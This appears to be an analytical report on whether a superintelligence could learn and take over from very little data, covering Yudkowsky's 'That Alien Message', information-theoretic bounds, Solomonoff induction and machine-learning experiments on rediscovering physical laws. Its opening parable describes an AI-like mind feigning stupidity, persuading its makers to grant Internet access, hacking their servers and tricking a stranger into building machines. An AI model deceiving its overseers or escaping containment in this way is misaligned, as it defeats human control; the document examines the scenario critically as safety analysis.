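# Machine-learning sample efficiency and the claim that a superintelligence could take over from very little data

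## The claim that a superintelligence would need very little data

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a task. A chess program that reaches master strength after a thousand practice games is more sample-efficient than one that needs a million. The term comes from machine learning, but the idea also appears in arguments about the dangers of AI. Some scenarios of AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes control from the people who built it, involve a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Several scenarios written before 2015 assume that a sufficiently intelligent system could infer enough about its surroundings from very little data to act on them decisively. This report calls that assumption the sparse-data premise.

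### The message and the apple

The best-known statement of the premise is a parable, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It imagines a human race with an average IQ of 140 on today's scale. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People record the flickers as bits. After a month and a half the sequence stops at 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell.

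Physicists and cryptographers study the first grid for ten years before the next one arrives. They narrow their theories to two: the grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a lattice whose cells change by a fixed local rule. The first 128 bits of the second grid favour the five-dimensional space. The third grid supplies information about accelerations, and the physicists have to make major revisions to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as they expect. The seven grids total about 3.7 megabytes.

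The senders turn out to live in the five-dimensional world and simulate humanity's universe on a computer. Over the following ages, people work out how such beings probably evolved and think, and pretend to be stupid. Once the senders explain how to reply, the humans talk them into granting Internet access and break into their servers. They read a few of the senders' physics papers, solve the local equivalent of protein folding, and get an unsuspecting stranger to mix the contents of mailed vials, which hold the parts of self-assembling machines. All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. The humans in the parable represent an AI, and the senders represent its makers.

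Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. In an example that later critics focused on, he wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence, one that revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule with each observation, "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the dominant hypothesis. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky added that the superintelligence might even guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later reposting on the forum LessWrong, gives a much milder summary, in which a huge team of experts derives something like Galileo's law of constant acceleration from one or two frames.

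If a superintelligence would need very little data, withholding data would do little to prevent a takeover, because the system could make up for missing observations by thinking harder, and it would think very fast. A developer could not rely on containing it by giving it no network, no library and only a single camera. Nor could the developer count on experiments taking time and equipment that somebody would notice, because the system would need few of them.

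The parable is less extreme than that. Its humans work out physics from the grids, but they escape using long conversation, Internet access and the published results of other people's experiments. Readers tend to remember the first part, and Yudkowsky's later restatements also focus on it.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky accepted that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce from it, but he argued that this limit is far above anything people are used to. He wrote that a learner cannot expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

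Suppose each hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and the hypotheses that predict a 1 hold a share p of the probability. The bit is a 1 with probability p, which eliminates a share 1 − p, and a 0 with probability 1 − p, which eliminates a share p. The expected share eliminated is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is highest at one half, when p is one half. A single bit can eliminate more than half, but only if it was the less likely outcome.

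From this follows a minimum price for any hypothesis. A prior is the probability that a learner gives a hypothesis before it sees the data in question. Let a hypothesis H have the prior 2⁻ᵏ. Bayes' rule then gives its probability after the data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × 2⁻ᵏ / P(D)

Since P(D | H) cannot exceed 1, the posterior probability of H can approach 1 only if P(D) was about 2⁻ᵏ or smaller. Data that improbable carry at least about k bits of information, so a learner needs at least about k informative bits to become confident of H. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applied this to a pool of 100 million candidate theories. Identifying the right one takes about 27 bits, and a test that provides only 20 bits leaves about a hundred candidates. He concluded that Einstein must have had plenty of evidence for general relativity before the eclipse measurements of 1919, because otherwise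 the right equations could never have come to his attention.

Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* uses a lottery to distinguish bits of evidence, which measure how informative an observation is, from the bits on a hard drive. In the example, a box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for one in four losing tickets, so each beep provides two bits of evidence. If fourteen independent boxes all beep for the same ticket, its odds of being the winner rise from 1 in 131 million to 2 to 1. Fourteen boxes that beeped at random could beep just as often but would provide no evidence.

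In the apple example, a webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds 7,372,800 raw bits. If a theory fits into a one-kilobyte program (8,192 bits) and is given the prior 2⁻⁸¹⁹², one frame has 900 times as many raw bits as the bound requires, and three frames have 2,700 times as many. A single frame could in principle be enough if just one raw bit in 900 bore on the theory.

That arithmetic is the strongest support for the premise, and it is valid as a lower bound. It does not establish how many of the seven million bits are relevant to gravity.

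### The ideal learner

The argument draws on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of a learner that wastes no information. The learner considers every hypothesis about the source of the data that could be written as a computer program. Each hypothesis ν starts with a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so hypotheses with shorter programs start with higher weights. The learner predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every bit of data.

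*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a limit on such a learner's errors. If the data follow a deterministic rule with starting weight w, the probabilities the learner assigns to wrong next symbols add up to at most ln(1/w), even over an infinite sequence. For a rule with an 8,192-bit program, the limit is 8,192 × ln 2, or about 5,680. Once the total is close to that limit, the learner can assign very little more probability to wrong symbols.

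No computer can run the procedure, because no program can work out K for every hypothesis. The length of a program also depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) illustrates this with a string of zeros. In a natural programming language, "all zeros" is the simpler pattern, but in a contrived one "zeros first, then ones" can be simpler, and a learner that uses it will predict ones. The two learners eventually agree, but they may disagree while they have little data, which is the period the sparse-data premise concerns. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, granted that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler, the program that translates one language into another. One remedy he discussed is to give the learner background knowledge as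 a separate input, so that hypotheses in line with that knowledge become short.

This worry is weaker for the apple example than for a string of a dozen zeros, because three webcam frames are much longer than a small compiler. But it applies again if only a few hundred of the bits in those frames help distinguish between rival laws of gravity.

### What the frames leave out

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023), published in April 2023 by a pseudonymous computational physicist, is the most detailed criticism of the apple sentence. Much of it concerns redundancy. Neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one another, and so do successive frames. After twenty frames of steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds very little information. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on produces many raw bits but hardly more information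 than a toy camera.

Three frames do show some physics. At 30 frames per second, an apple in free fall covers about 1.1 centimetres more in the second interval than in the first. If the picture spans a metre, that difference is an easily measured seven pixels. So a good learner could plausibly get as far as inferring constant acceleration.

Newton's theory goes further and holds that all masses attract each other, and here the frames are no help. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

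F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.01) / 0.25 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

and dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal printed 2 × 10⁻¹², roughly ten times too small, but the slip does not rescue the apple.) From rest, with no other force acting, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. That is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In fact two apples that fall side by side without drawing together look like evidence against attraction, unless the observer already suspects that an enormous mass lies out of view.

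Other explanations fit the frames just as well, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship or ground that exerts a constant pull on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Very different observations favoured general relativity over Newton's theory: a slow drift in Mercury's orbit over centuries, and a bending of starlight near the Sun by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers measured during an eclipse.

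The same objection seems even stronger in terms of program length. A program that reproduces the video has to describe the apple, the light and the camera as well as a law of motion. If two programs differ only in the law and produce the same pixels, the video is no evidence for either law, and the shorter program keeps its advantage. The Earth's pull strengthens by about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre, which no webcam can register, so constant acceleration and an inverse-square law produce the same video. The millions of bits that describe the apple's skin and the shadows do not help to choose between the two laws.

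Defenders of the sentence reply that Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be *a hypothesis*, one of millions that a superintelligence could consider, nearly all of them at low probability. titotal rejected this reading, arguing that a monkey at a typewriter might also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the frames yield usable knowledge. titotal seems to be right, at least about takeover, because a theory that the learner still thinks very improbable is a poor basis for a plan. Solomonoff induction also gives general relativity some weight before the first frame arrives, so on a weak enough reading the sentence is true even of an ideal learner with no webcam.

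A better reply draws on Solomonoff induction itself. titotal's superintelligence works like a human physicist doing a modelling exercise, but an ideal learner would use every faint correlation in the picture, including refraction in a drop of water, colour fringes from the lens, and even the fact that somebody built a camera and pointed it at an apple. Perhaps few simple universes contain camera-makers and those few have something like our physics. Yudkowsky had this kind of inference in mind when he described a reasoner with infinite computing power that simulates all possible simple universes and looks for the ones that match its data. The reply weakens titotal's case, because a law that leaves no trace in the apple's motion might leave one elsewhere in the frame. But no one has worked out how many bits of information such clues provide. titotal's two sample pictures were also computer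 graphics, whose makers had programmed in neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, and a learner with only two pictures can't be sure that they aren't graphics of this kind.

### Three separate claims

Much of the quarrel comes from running together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The data contain enough information to answer the question.
2. Some learner that could actually be built would extract that information.
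3. The AI systems that people do build will extract it.

The bit bound and Solomonoff induction concern only whether the data contain the information. A working learner may still be far from able to extract it, and cryptography is the clearest example. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. An observer with unlimited computing power can try every seed and then predict the rest of the string perfectly. To any observer with realistic computing power, a strong generator's output looks like random noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of information on this fact. It defines "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset, so the amount depends on the observer.

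Computation can produce useful knowledge without new data, as when mathematicians reason from axioms, and this gives the claim some support. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman by practicing against itself, with only the rules and no human games to learn from. Computation can replace observation in that case because the rules fix everything about the game, but a boxed AI with a webcam does not have the rules of the world outside.

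*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a reply to the apple sentence by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes between what could in principle be inferred from some data and what a real system could infer. The author grants, for the sake of argument, that three frames contain the theory of gravity, but doubts that any superintelligence would find it there. The reply compares this to the travelling salesman problem, in which a map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through a few hundred cities, but checking every route would take longer than the universe will last. The author admits that this analogy proves nothing about physics. The reply also argues that quick learners are quick because they reuse what they learned earlier, so a superintelligence that starts out knowing nothing may be a contradiction in terms.

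A learner that comes very close to the ideal on average can still make large errors in a particular environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors whose average performance falls short of the ideal by at most η bits. They proved that in an environment with prior weight w, the extra error can grow to the order of η/w. For an environment with a 30-bit program, a shortfall of a thousandth of a bit allows a total error of around a million. In their construction, the predictor guesses at random for a long time after an opening stretch of data to which the ideal learner assigns a very low probability. This adds almost nothing to the average error, because that opening almost never occurs. But in the one environment where it does occur, the predictor is useless for as long as the guessing lasts.

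Li and Teng also proved that the damage stays small, on the order of η, when averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights. So a near-ideal learner can do very well in the kinds of world it was prepared for but have no comparable guarantee in a strange one. This counts against the premise, because the physicists in the parable face an extremely strange world.

Yudkowsky himself wrote that he would bet, though not at very extreme odds, against anyone, even a Bayesian superintelligence, coming remotely close to using its sensory data efficiently. His argument needed only a system well above the human level. When a reader asked for a proof of concept, such as giving an approximate Solomonoff learner three frames of a falling ball, he answered that once an AI could pass such a test, people would either have solved the safety problem already or be as good as dead. Supporters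 of the premise could point to a program that recovered equations from the motion of a pendulum, but there was little else to test.

Machine learning has since produced many learning systems, and their results are evidence about both what people can build and what they are building. When a system learns a task from very little data, it shows that such a system can be built for that task. A failure is weaker evidence about what can be built, since it shows only that one design falls short. It is stronger evidence about what people will build, because they make new systems largely by extending existing methods.

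### Two ways to count the data

One of the first readers of *That Alien Message* objected that its physicists had more to work from than a few grids. They had grown up in a world full of sights and sounds, and the reader argued that a mind that had known only the grids could not have made sense of them. Any comparison between learners must therefore first distinguish the data a learner is given for a task from what it had already learned.

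From-scratch efficiency is sample efficiency measured over all the training data a system has used, starting from an untrained state. Marginal efficiency is sample efficiency on one further task after earlier training is finished. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1*, a LessWrong essay, calls this comparison unfair because the teenager already has nearly two decades of experience. The same neural network can look very inefficient when it starts untrained and very efficient when it starts from good earlier training. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes agreed in the comments that the raw numbers mislead, but denied that this explains the gap away. He pointed out that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years' worth of time in games, videos and books and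 then learn to drive in 30 hours.

The distinction is hard to avoid with language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The text is divided into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit and one eighth gives 3 bits. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total penalty. Afterwards the model can often pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in its prompt with no change to the weights. This is called in-context learning. Li and Teng describe an idealised version in which training on many tasks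 gives the model a prior over tasks, and the examples in the prompt update that prior.

The bit bound shows how much such a prior can matter. A theory with a prior of 2⁻⁸¹⁹² needs at least 8,192 informative bits. If earlier training has raised its probability to 2⁻²⁰, as few as 20 more bits may be enough. The learner then seems very fast, but only because this count excludes what it learned earlier.

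The superintelligence in the 2008 webcam example learns from scratch, or nearly so, and nobody has proposed building an AI capable of takeover that way. A model trained on physics textbooks can write out Einstein's equations without watching an apple fall. It might lack knowledge that no textbook contains, such as the layout of a particular network, the habits of its overseers or the behaviour of a new material. The pressing question for such a system is how many observations of an unfamiliar situation it needs, given what it already knows, before it can act there with confidence.

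## Finding laws of physics in recorded motion

In April 2009, about a year after *That Alien Message*, Schmidt and Lipson of Cornell University published *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009). It described a program, later released as Eureqa, that took recordings of pendulums and sliding carts and returned equations for the laws of their motion. Because the program could recover a law from a small table of numbers, it looked like a small working version of the physicists in *That Alien Message*. *Being Isaac Newton* (2009), a news item about the work, suggested that Newton, given a supercomputer, would have had it watch apples fall. A much larger experiment in 2025 gave a general-purpose neural network twenty billion numbers from ten million simulated solar systems, with almost no guidance about physics, and the network did not recover a law.

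### A search through equations

Ordinary regression starts from an equation whose form a person has chosen, such as a straight line, and fits only the constants. Eureqa's method, symbolic regression, searches for the form as well:

1. The program assembles random equations from building blocks: the measured variables, constants, and operations such as addition, multiplication, sine and cosine.
2. It scores each equation against the data.
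3. It keeps the better equations, drops the worse ones, and makes new ones by changing an element at random or by joining part of one equation to part of another.
4. It repeats the scoring and the changes for many generations, then returns a short list with the most accurate equation it has found at each level of complexity.

In a demonstration on points from an ellipse, one lineage of expressions started at x + x − c − y and, after thirteen recorded changes, reached the right form, y² + cx².

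Schmidt and Lipson wanted conservation laws, which are equations for a quantity, such as energy, that stays constant while the parts of a system move. But endless expressions stay constant for no physical reason. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 for any angle θ. Their scoring method therefore required a candidate to predict how one variable changes relative to another. Suppose a point moves around a circle and the candidate is f = x² + y². If f stays constant, small changes in x and y must satisfy 2xΔx + 2yΔy = 0, so Δx/Δy = −y/x, and the program can check that ratio against the recording. The sine and cosine identity fails because it predicts no ratio.

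The hardest test was a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which moves chaotically at high energy. Cameras tracked infrared markers on the two arms. The researchers converted the marker positions into two angles, smoothed out the noise and calculated the angular velocities. Their file for the real double pendulum has 1,520 time points with four numbers each, or 6,080 numbers. At 32 bits per number, that is about 195,000 bits, less than 3 percent of the raw bits in one webcam frame of the apple.

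After 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores, the program had found that this expression stays constant:

k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄ cos θ₁ − k₅ cos θ₂

The θs are the angles of the two arms, the ωs are their angular velocities and the ks are fitted constants. The first three terms are kinetic energy and the last two are potential energy, so the program found the conservation of energy for this device. With data from 100 simulated double pendulums of different masses and lengths, it also worked out how the constants depend on mass and length. One number, 19.6, stayed the same throughout. It is twice the acceleration of free fall near the Earth's surface in metres per second squared. The equation doesn't show that masses attract each other. It describes gravity only as a constant downward pull, which is about as much as a good learner could get from the apple video.

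The bit bound helps explain why so little data was enough. Schmidt and Lipson estimated that the program could build roughly 10¹⁰⁸ equations, ignoring the values of the constants. Picking one of that many equally probable candidates takes about 359 bits. Even if nearly all of the 195,000 recorded bits were redundant, enough would remain to identify the equation and fit its constants.

### What the builders supplied

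According to the paper's abstract, the program worked "[w]ithout any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Much of the later argument was about that phrase.

The researchers' choices steered the result, as they acknowledged. Given only positions, the program found that a pendulum moves on a circle. Given velocities too, it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found the equation of motion. The choice of recordings also mattered. Given only fast, chaotic swings, the program produced the conservation of angular momentum, which holds only approximately, when gravity is weak compared with the motion. Given only gentle swings, it produced approximations that work for small angles. It found the exact energy law only when the researchers combined the two kinds of recording. A person then picked the final equation from a list of about ten.

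Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, went further and argued that the scoring rule itself contains classical mechanics. They first proved that the published formula for systems with more than two variables gives every equation a perfect score, because it feeds the measured ratio into the prediction and the candidate cancels out. They then reconstructed a rule that could have produced the reported results. For a position x with velocity v and acceleration a, it looks for a function f that satisfies

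v ∂f/∂x + a ∂f/∂v = 0

Hamilton's equations, a reformulation of Newton's mechanics, imply that the energy of a simple system satisfies this rule. With the opposite sign, the rule reduces in simple cases to Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. Hillar and Sommer concluded that the claim of no prior knowledge appears to be false. *Science* rejected their comment, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal to the first version, which they had circulated in 2009.

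This criticism seems too strong for a single pendulum. The left side of the equation is the rate at which f changes over time, so the rule requires only that something stay constant, and a learner could have that idea without knowing any mechanics. The criticism is more convincing for two arms. In that case the reconstructed rule tests for a balance within one pair of variables, but a quantity is conserved as long as the changes in all the variables together cancel.

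A LessWrong reader cited the Cornell program and a robot called Adam as support for the sparse-data premise. King, Rowland and colleagues built Adam to work out which yeast genes encode certain enzymes. *The Automation of Science* (2009) describes how it forms hypotheses, runs its own growth experiments and interprets the results. The reader argued that if narrow programs already do simple science orders of magnitude better than people, it is more likely that a superintelligence could do hard science. The reader did not expect either machine to deduce general relativity from a blade of grass.

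Silas Barta, another reader, replied that it is easy to get such results by giving a machine "89 of the 90 bits" of the right hypothesis and then acting surprised when it finds the last one. The Cornell team had recognised that a few variables could describe a whole visual scene. They had picked heavy components and short recordings, so that air resistance hardly mattered, and they had told the program to look for something constant. Yudkowsky called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed with Barta that it did not support what he himself had written about a Bayesian superintelligence.

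Barta's 89 bits are a figure of speech, and they understate what the program did, because nobody gave it the form of the energy equation. It had to find that among those 10¹⁰⁸ candidates. When the researchers removed cosine from the functions it could use, it wrote the single pendulum's law with a shifted sine, and when they removed sine as well, it found a polynomial that approximates the same curve. The recordings were also messier than Barta suggested, since the double pendulum's data had both noise and damping. But he was right about the step that matters most for the apple, which is choosing the variables. A machine watching a video of the double pendulum would have to discover that the equations should be about two angles and their velocities. Here, people who knew mechanics had chosen those variables before the search began.

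Adam is even weaker evidence. Its builders gave it a detailed logical model of yeast metabolism, which narrowed the range of hypotheses it had to consider, and its work produced 6.6 million measurements of cell growth.

The reader who had brought up the two machines also said that a person given the same table of numbers would need years to write down a conserved quantity by hand. That may well be true, but it concerns how fast a machine can search, and the premise also requires the machine to have a way of choosing where to search.

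### Gravitation from the solar system

The pendulum program could not have found Newton's law of gravitation, because its data came from one small device on the Earth's surface. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues tried to find that law from the motions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained on 30 years of positions and velocities from a NASA database, taken at half-hour intervals, which gave roughly 526,000 time points.

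In the first stage of their method, a neural network learns a force between each pair of bodies from the distance and direction between them. The surrounding code makes the two forces in a pair equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. It then applies his second law, adding up the forces on each body and dividing by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration. That number takes the place of mass in the law, so training turns it into an estimate of the body's mass. In the second stage, symbolic regression uses 500 examples to look for a formula that matches the force the network has learned.

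Newton's formula was the best of more than a hundred million tested. It makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and to the inverse square of the distance between them. The masses estimated with the network were off by about 9 percent on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from.

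Some masses stayed uncertain no matter how long the training ran. Mercury and Venus have no moons and barely disturb anything else in the dataset, so the recorded motions contain little information about their masses. Any learner, however intelligent, would need other data to determine them accurately.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some assumptions, and that their own result depended on Newton's second and third laws and on spherical symmetry. Those assumptions left one function of distance and two masses to find. Newton's achievement also included the second and third laws, so the word "rediscovering" in the paper's title describes only part of what he did.

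### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took away most of that help. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict where planets go next. Kepler had described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. The researchers asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler would also arrive at something like Newton's explanation.

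The training set held ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a record of 1,000 positions. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so that predicting a planet's next position became the same kind of task as predicting the next word. The set contained 20 billion tokens, over three million times as many numbers as Eureqa had for the double pendulum. The trained network, with 109 million weights, predicted held-out orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

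Good predictions do not settle what a network has learned, because a law of force and a knack for continuing curves can give the same answers on familiar orbits. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how the network generalises from a few examples of something new. When data leave several rules open, every learner tends towards some of them, and this tendency is its inductive bias. Their test, the inductive-bias probe, works as follows:

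1. Take the true state of a planet, meaning its position and velocity relative to the sun and the masses involved. In Newton's mechanics, everything about the future orbit follows from this.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each one, the value to predict is a different simple function of the state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network a little further on each dataset, and collect the copies' predictions for orbits outside it.
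4. Compare them with the predictions of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

If the network had organised its knowledge around the Newtonian state, every copy would make similar predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, but not for orbits in different states. The network did poorly on both counts. The probe is in effect a test of marginal efficiency, and training on ten million solar systems had not prepared the network to learn a new fact about orbits from a hundred examples.

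The researchers then asked for the force itself. They gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, drew five samples of its predictions, which they called galaxies, and ran symbolic regression on each. The correct answer is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where the m's are the masses and r is the distance. The search returned these:

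| Sample | Force law that fits the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five leave out the distance, and none contains both masses and the distance. The individual formulas mean little, since an equation search will return something even when there is no law to find. But when the same search used the oracle's predictions on the same five samples, it returned Newton's law every time. The oracle was a very crude learner that looked up the two most similar states among its examples and estimated the force from those.

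So the examples of force and the equation search were both good enough. Unlike the transformer, the oracle was given information about which quantities matter.

A parallel experiment on the board game Othello suggests what the transformer had learned instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves, then tested whether they could reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move. This training still helped a transformer learn to tell which colour had more pieces. It reached 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one that started untrained.

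### Language models and the missing forces

Unlike a transformer trained only on coordinates, a language model has been trained on many physics books. Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems. For ten of the positions, the prompt also gave the size of the force, labelled only "outcome", and the model had to fill in the other 440. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun at the origin but did not identify the outcomes as forces.

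Most of the answers were poor, and symbolic regression on them did not recover Newton's law. Ten values were more than enough to work out the correct answers, though. In the sample prompt that the researchers printed, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying that outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.02118, and doing the same with the next disclosed outcome gives 0.02119. Anyone who thought of trying an inverse-square law could fix the constant from one value, confirm it with a second and calculate the rest.

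All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to apply it to an unlabelled column of numbers. This kind of failure is a problem for the premise, because a system in an unfamiliar situation will also have unlabelled observations. However, the test was small and much stronger models have replaced all three, so it is poor evidence about what language models can do at the end of 2026.

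### Adding the missing assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Kepler to Newton* what a transformer would need to find the force, and made three changes.

The first change was to give the network coordinates as plain numbers instead of 7,000 bins. A network that receives bins as tokens has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that even after 20 billion tokens, the network from the 2025 experiment had only a rough map of space, and a network that represents distances inaccurately can hardly learn a law about distance. With plain numbers, however, small errors accumulated until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

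With these two changes the network predicted orbits well, but it did so as Kepler would, using the orbit's ellipse rather than the force. The researchers tested for this with linear probes, which fit a weighted sum of the network's internal activity to a chosen quantity. When the network was given 100 past positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9.

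The third change was to let the network see only the two latest positions. The figures then swapped places: about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. A little algebra shows why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the only other thing the network has to supply is the acceleration, which for a given planet is the force up to a constant factor. With so short a history there is no long arc to which it could fit an ellipse.

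Liu and colleagues describe their assumptions as minimal, and they are minimal compared with building in Newton's second and third laws. But they limited the network to two positions because they knew that would be enough, since the law of motion involves acceleration and no higher rate of change. They also gave every sun the same strength of pull. In the 2025 data the suns differed in mass, and a sun's mass cannot be worked out from two positions of its planet, so a network limited to two positions could not have solved that version of the problem.

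The two papers also measured different things. Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour on new tasks because, as they had warned, finding a quantity inside a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. The 2026 paper reports no such test. Its network also didn't produce an equation, and the researchers acknowledge that they found the force because they knew to look for it.

Their most telling result may be that the Keplerian network predicted better than the Newtonian one. Fitting an ellipse to a long history averages out noise, so the Keplerian network makes smaller errors over many steps than a network that calculates forces. Training that rewards only accurate prediction of familiar orbits therefore does not favour learning Newton's laws, and more orbits of the same kind would not change this. Liu and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that only a network that has learned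 the mechanism would generalise to situations unlike its training data.

### Who narrows the hypotheses

In these experiments, the amount of data does not predict success. Eureqa found the law behind its data from 6,080 numbers, while the 2025 transformer failed to find the one behind its data from 20 billion. The programs succeeded when people had already reduced the problem to the right few variables and a manageable set of formulas. The transformer could represent a huge range of rules, and nothing in its training favoured the short rule that had generated all its data.

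An ideal learner would not have this problem. Newton's laws plus a list of starting conditions make a very compact program for describing ten million solar systems, so Solomonoff induction would give that program a lot of weight. But a learner that people actually built did not find the laws, even though the data contained enough information to identify them. This counts against the idea that a powerful general learner will find the laws behind its observations simply because the data is sufficient.

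A defender of the premise can fairly answer that people did the narrowing in the successful cases by using a skill, such as seeing that a double pendulum comes down to two angles, and that a superintelligence would presumably have more of that skill. Barta came close to this view when he wrote that we want an intelligence with a strong prior tilted towards the workings of this universe. If so, how quickly such a system learned in a new situation would depend on where its prior came from and how well it fitted.

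The Cornell experiments include a small example of a machine supplying part of its own prior. Schmidt and Lipson started one search on the double pendulum with pieces of equations that their program had already found for a single pendulum and a pair of coupled carts. This cut the search time from 30–40 hours to 7–8 hours. The program still used the same recordings, so this saved computation but not data, and people had chosen which earlier systems to borrow from.

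## How much text a language model needs, and whether the amount is falling

A language model gets its prior from pretraining, and developers now use tens of trillions of tokens to make that prior a good one. So far, that amount has gone up. If it were falling fast, it would matter less for the sparse-data premise, because a future learner might need only a tiny fraction of it. Researchers have found ways for a model to learn more from each token, but most of the gains they have measured are well below twentyfold.

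### What developers report

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020. Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, now use about a hundred times as many. Moonshot AI trained the model in *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3 in the same year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion for its smaller model and 33 trillion, or about 25 trillion words, for its larger one.

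These counts are only roughly comparable, because developers split text into tokens in different ways. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report of a Korean model, gives a count of 12.5 trillion tokens, but some of its tokens span several words. The developers calculated that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other schemes they compared.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many tokens they use to train their leading models. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

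Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in machine learning, estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. Datasets grew 110-fold in the six years from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4, or about 2.2-fold a year. Growth may therefore have slowed, at least among developers who publish their figures.

### The scaling law

Developers decide how much text to use with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. In the influential paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger models need less text to reach a given error. For a tenfold increase in computing, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 fits that advice, with 175 billion weights and fewer than two training tokens per weight.

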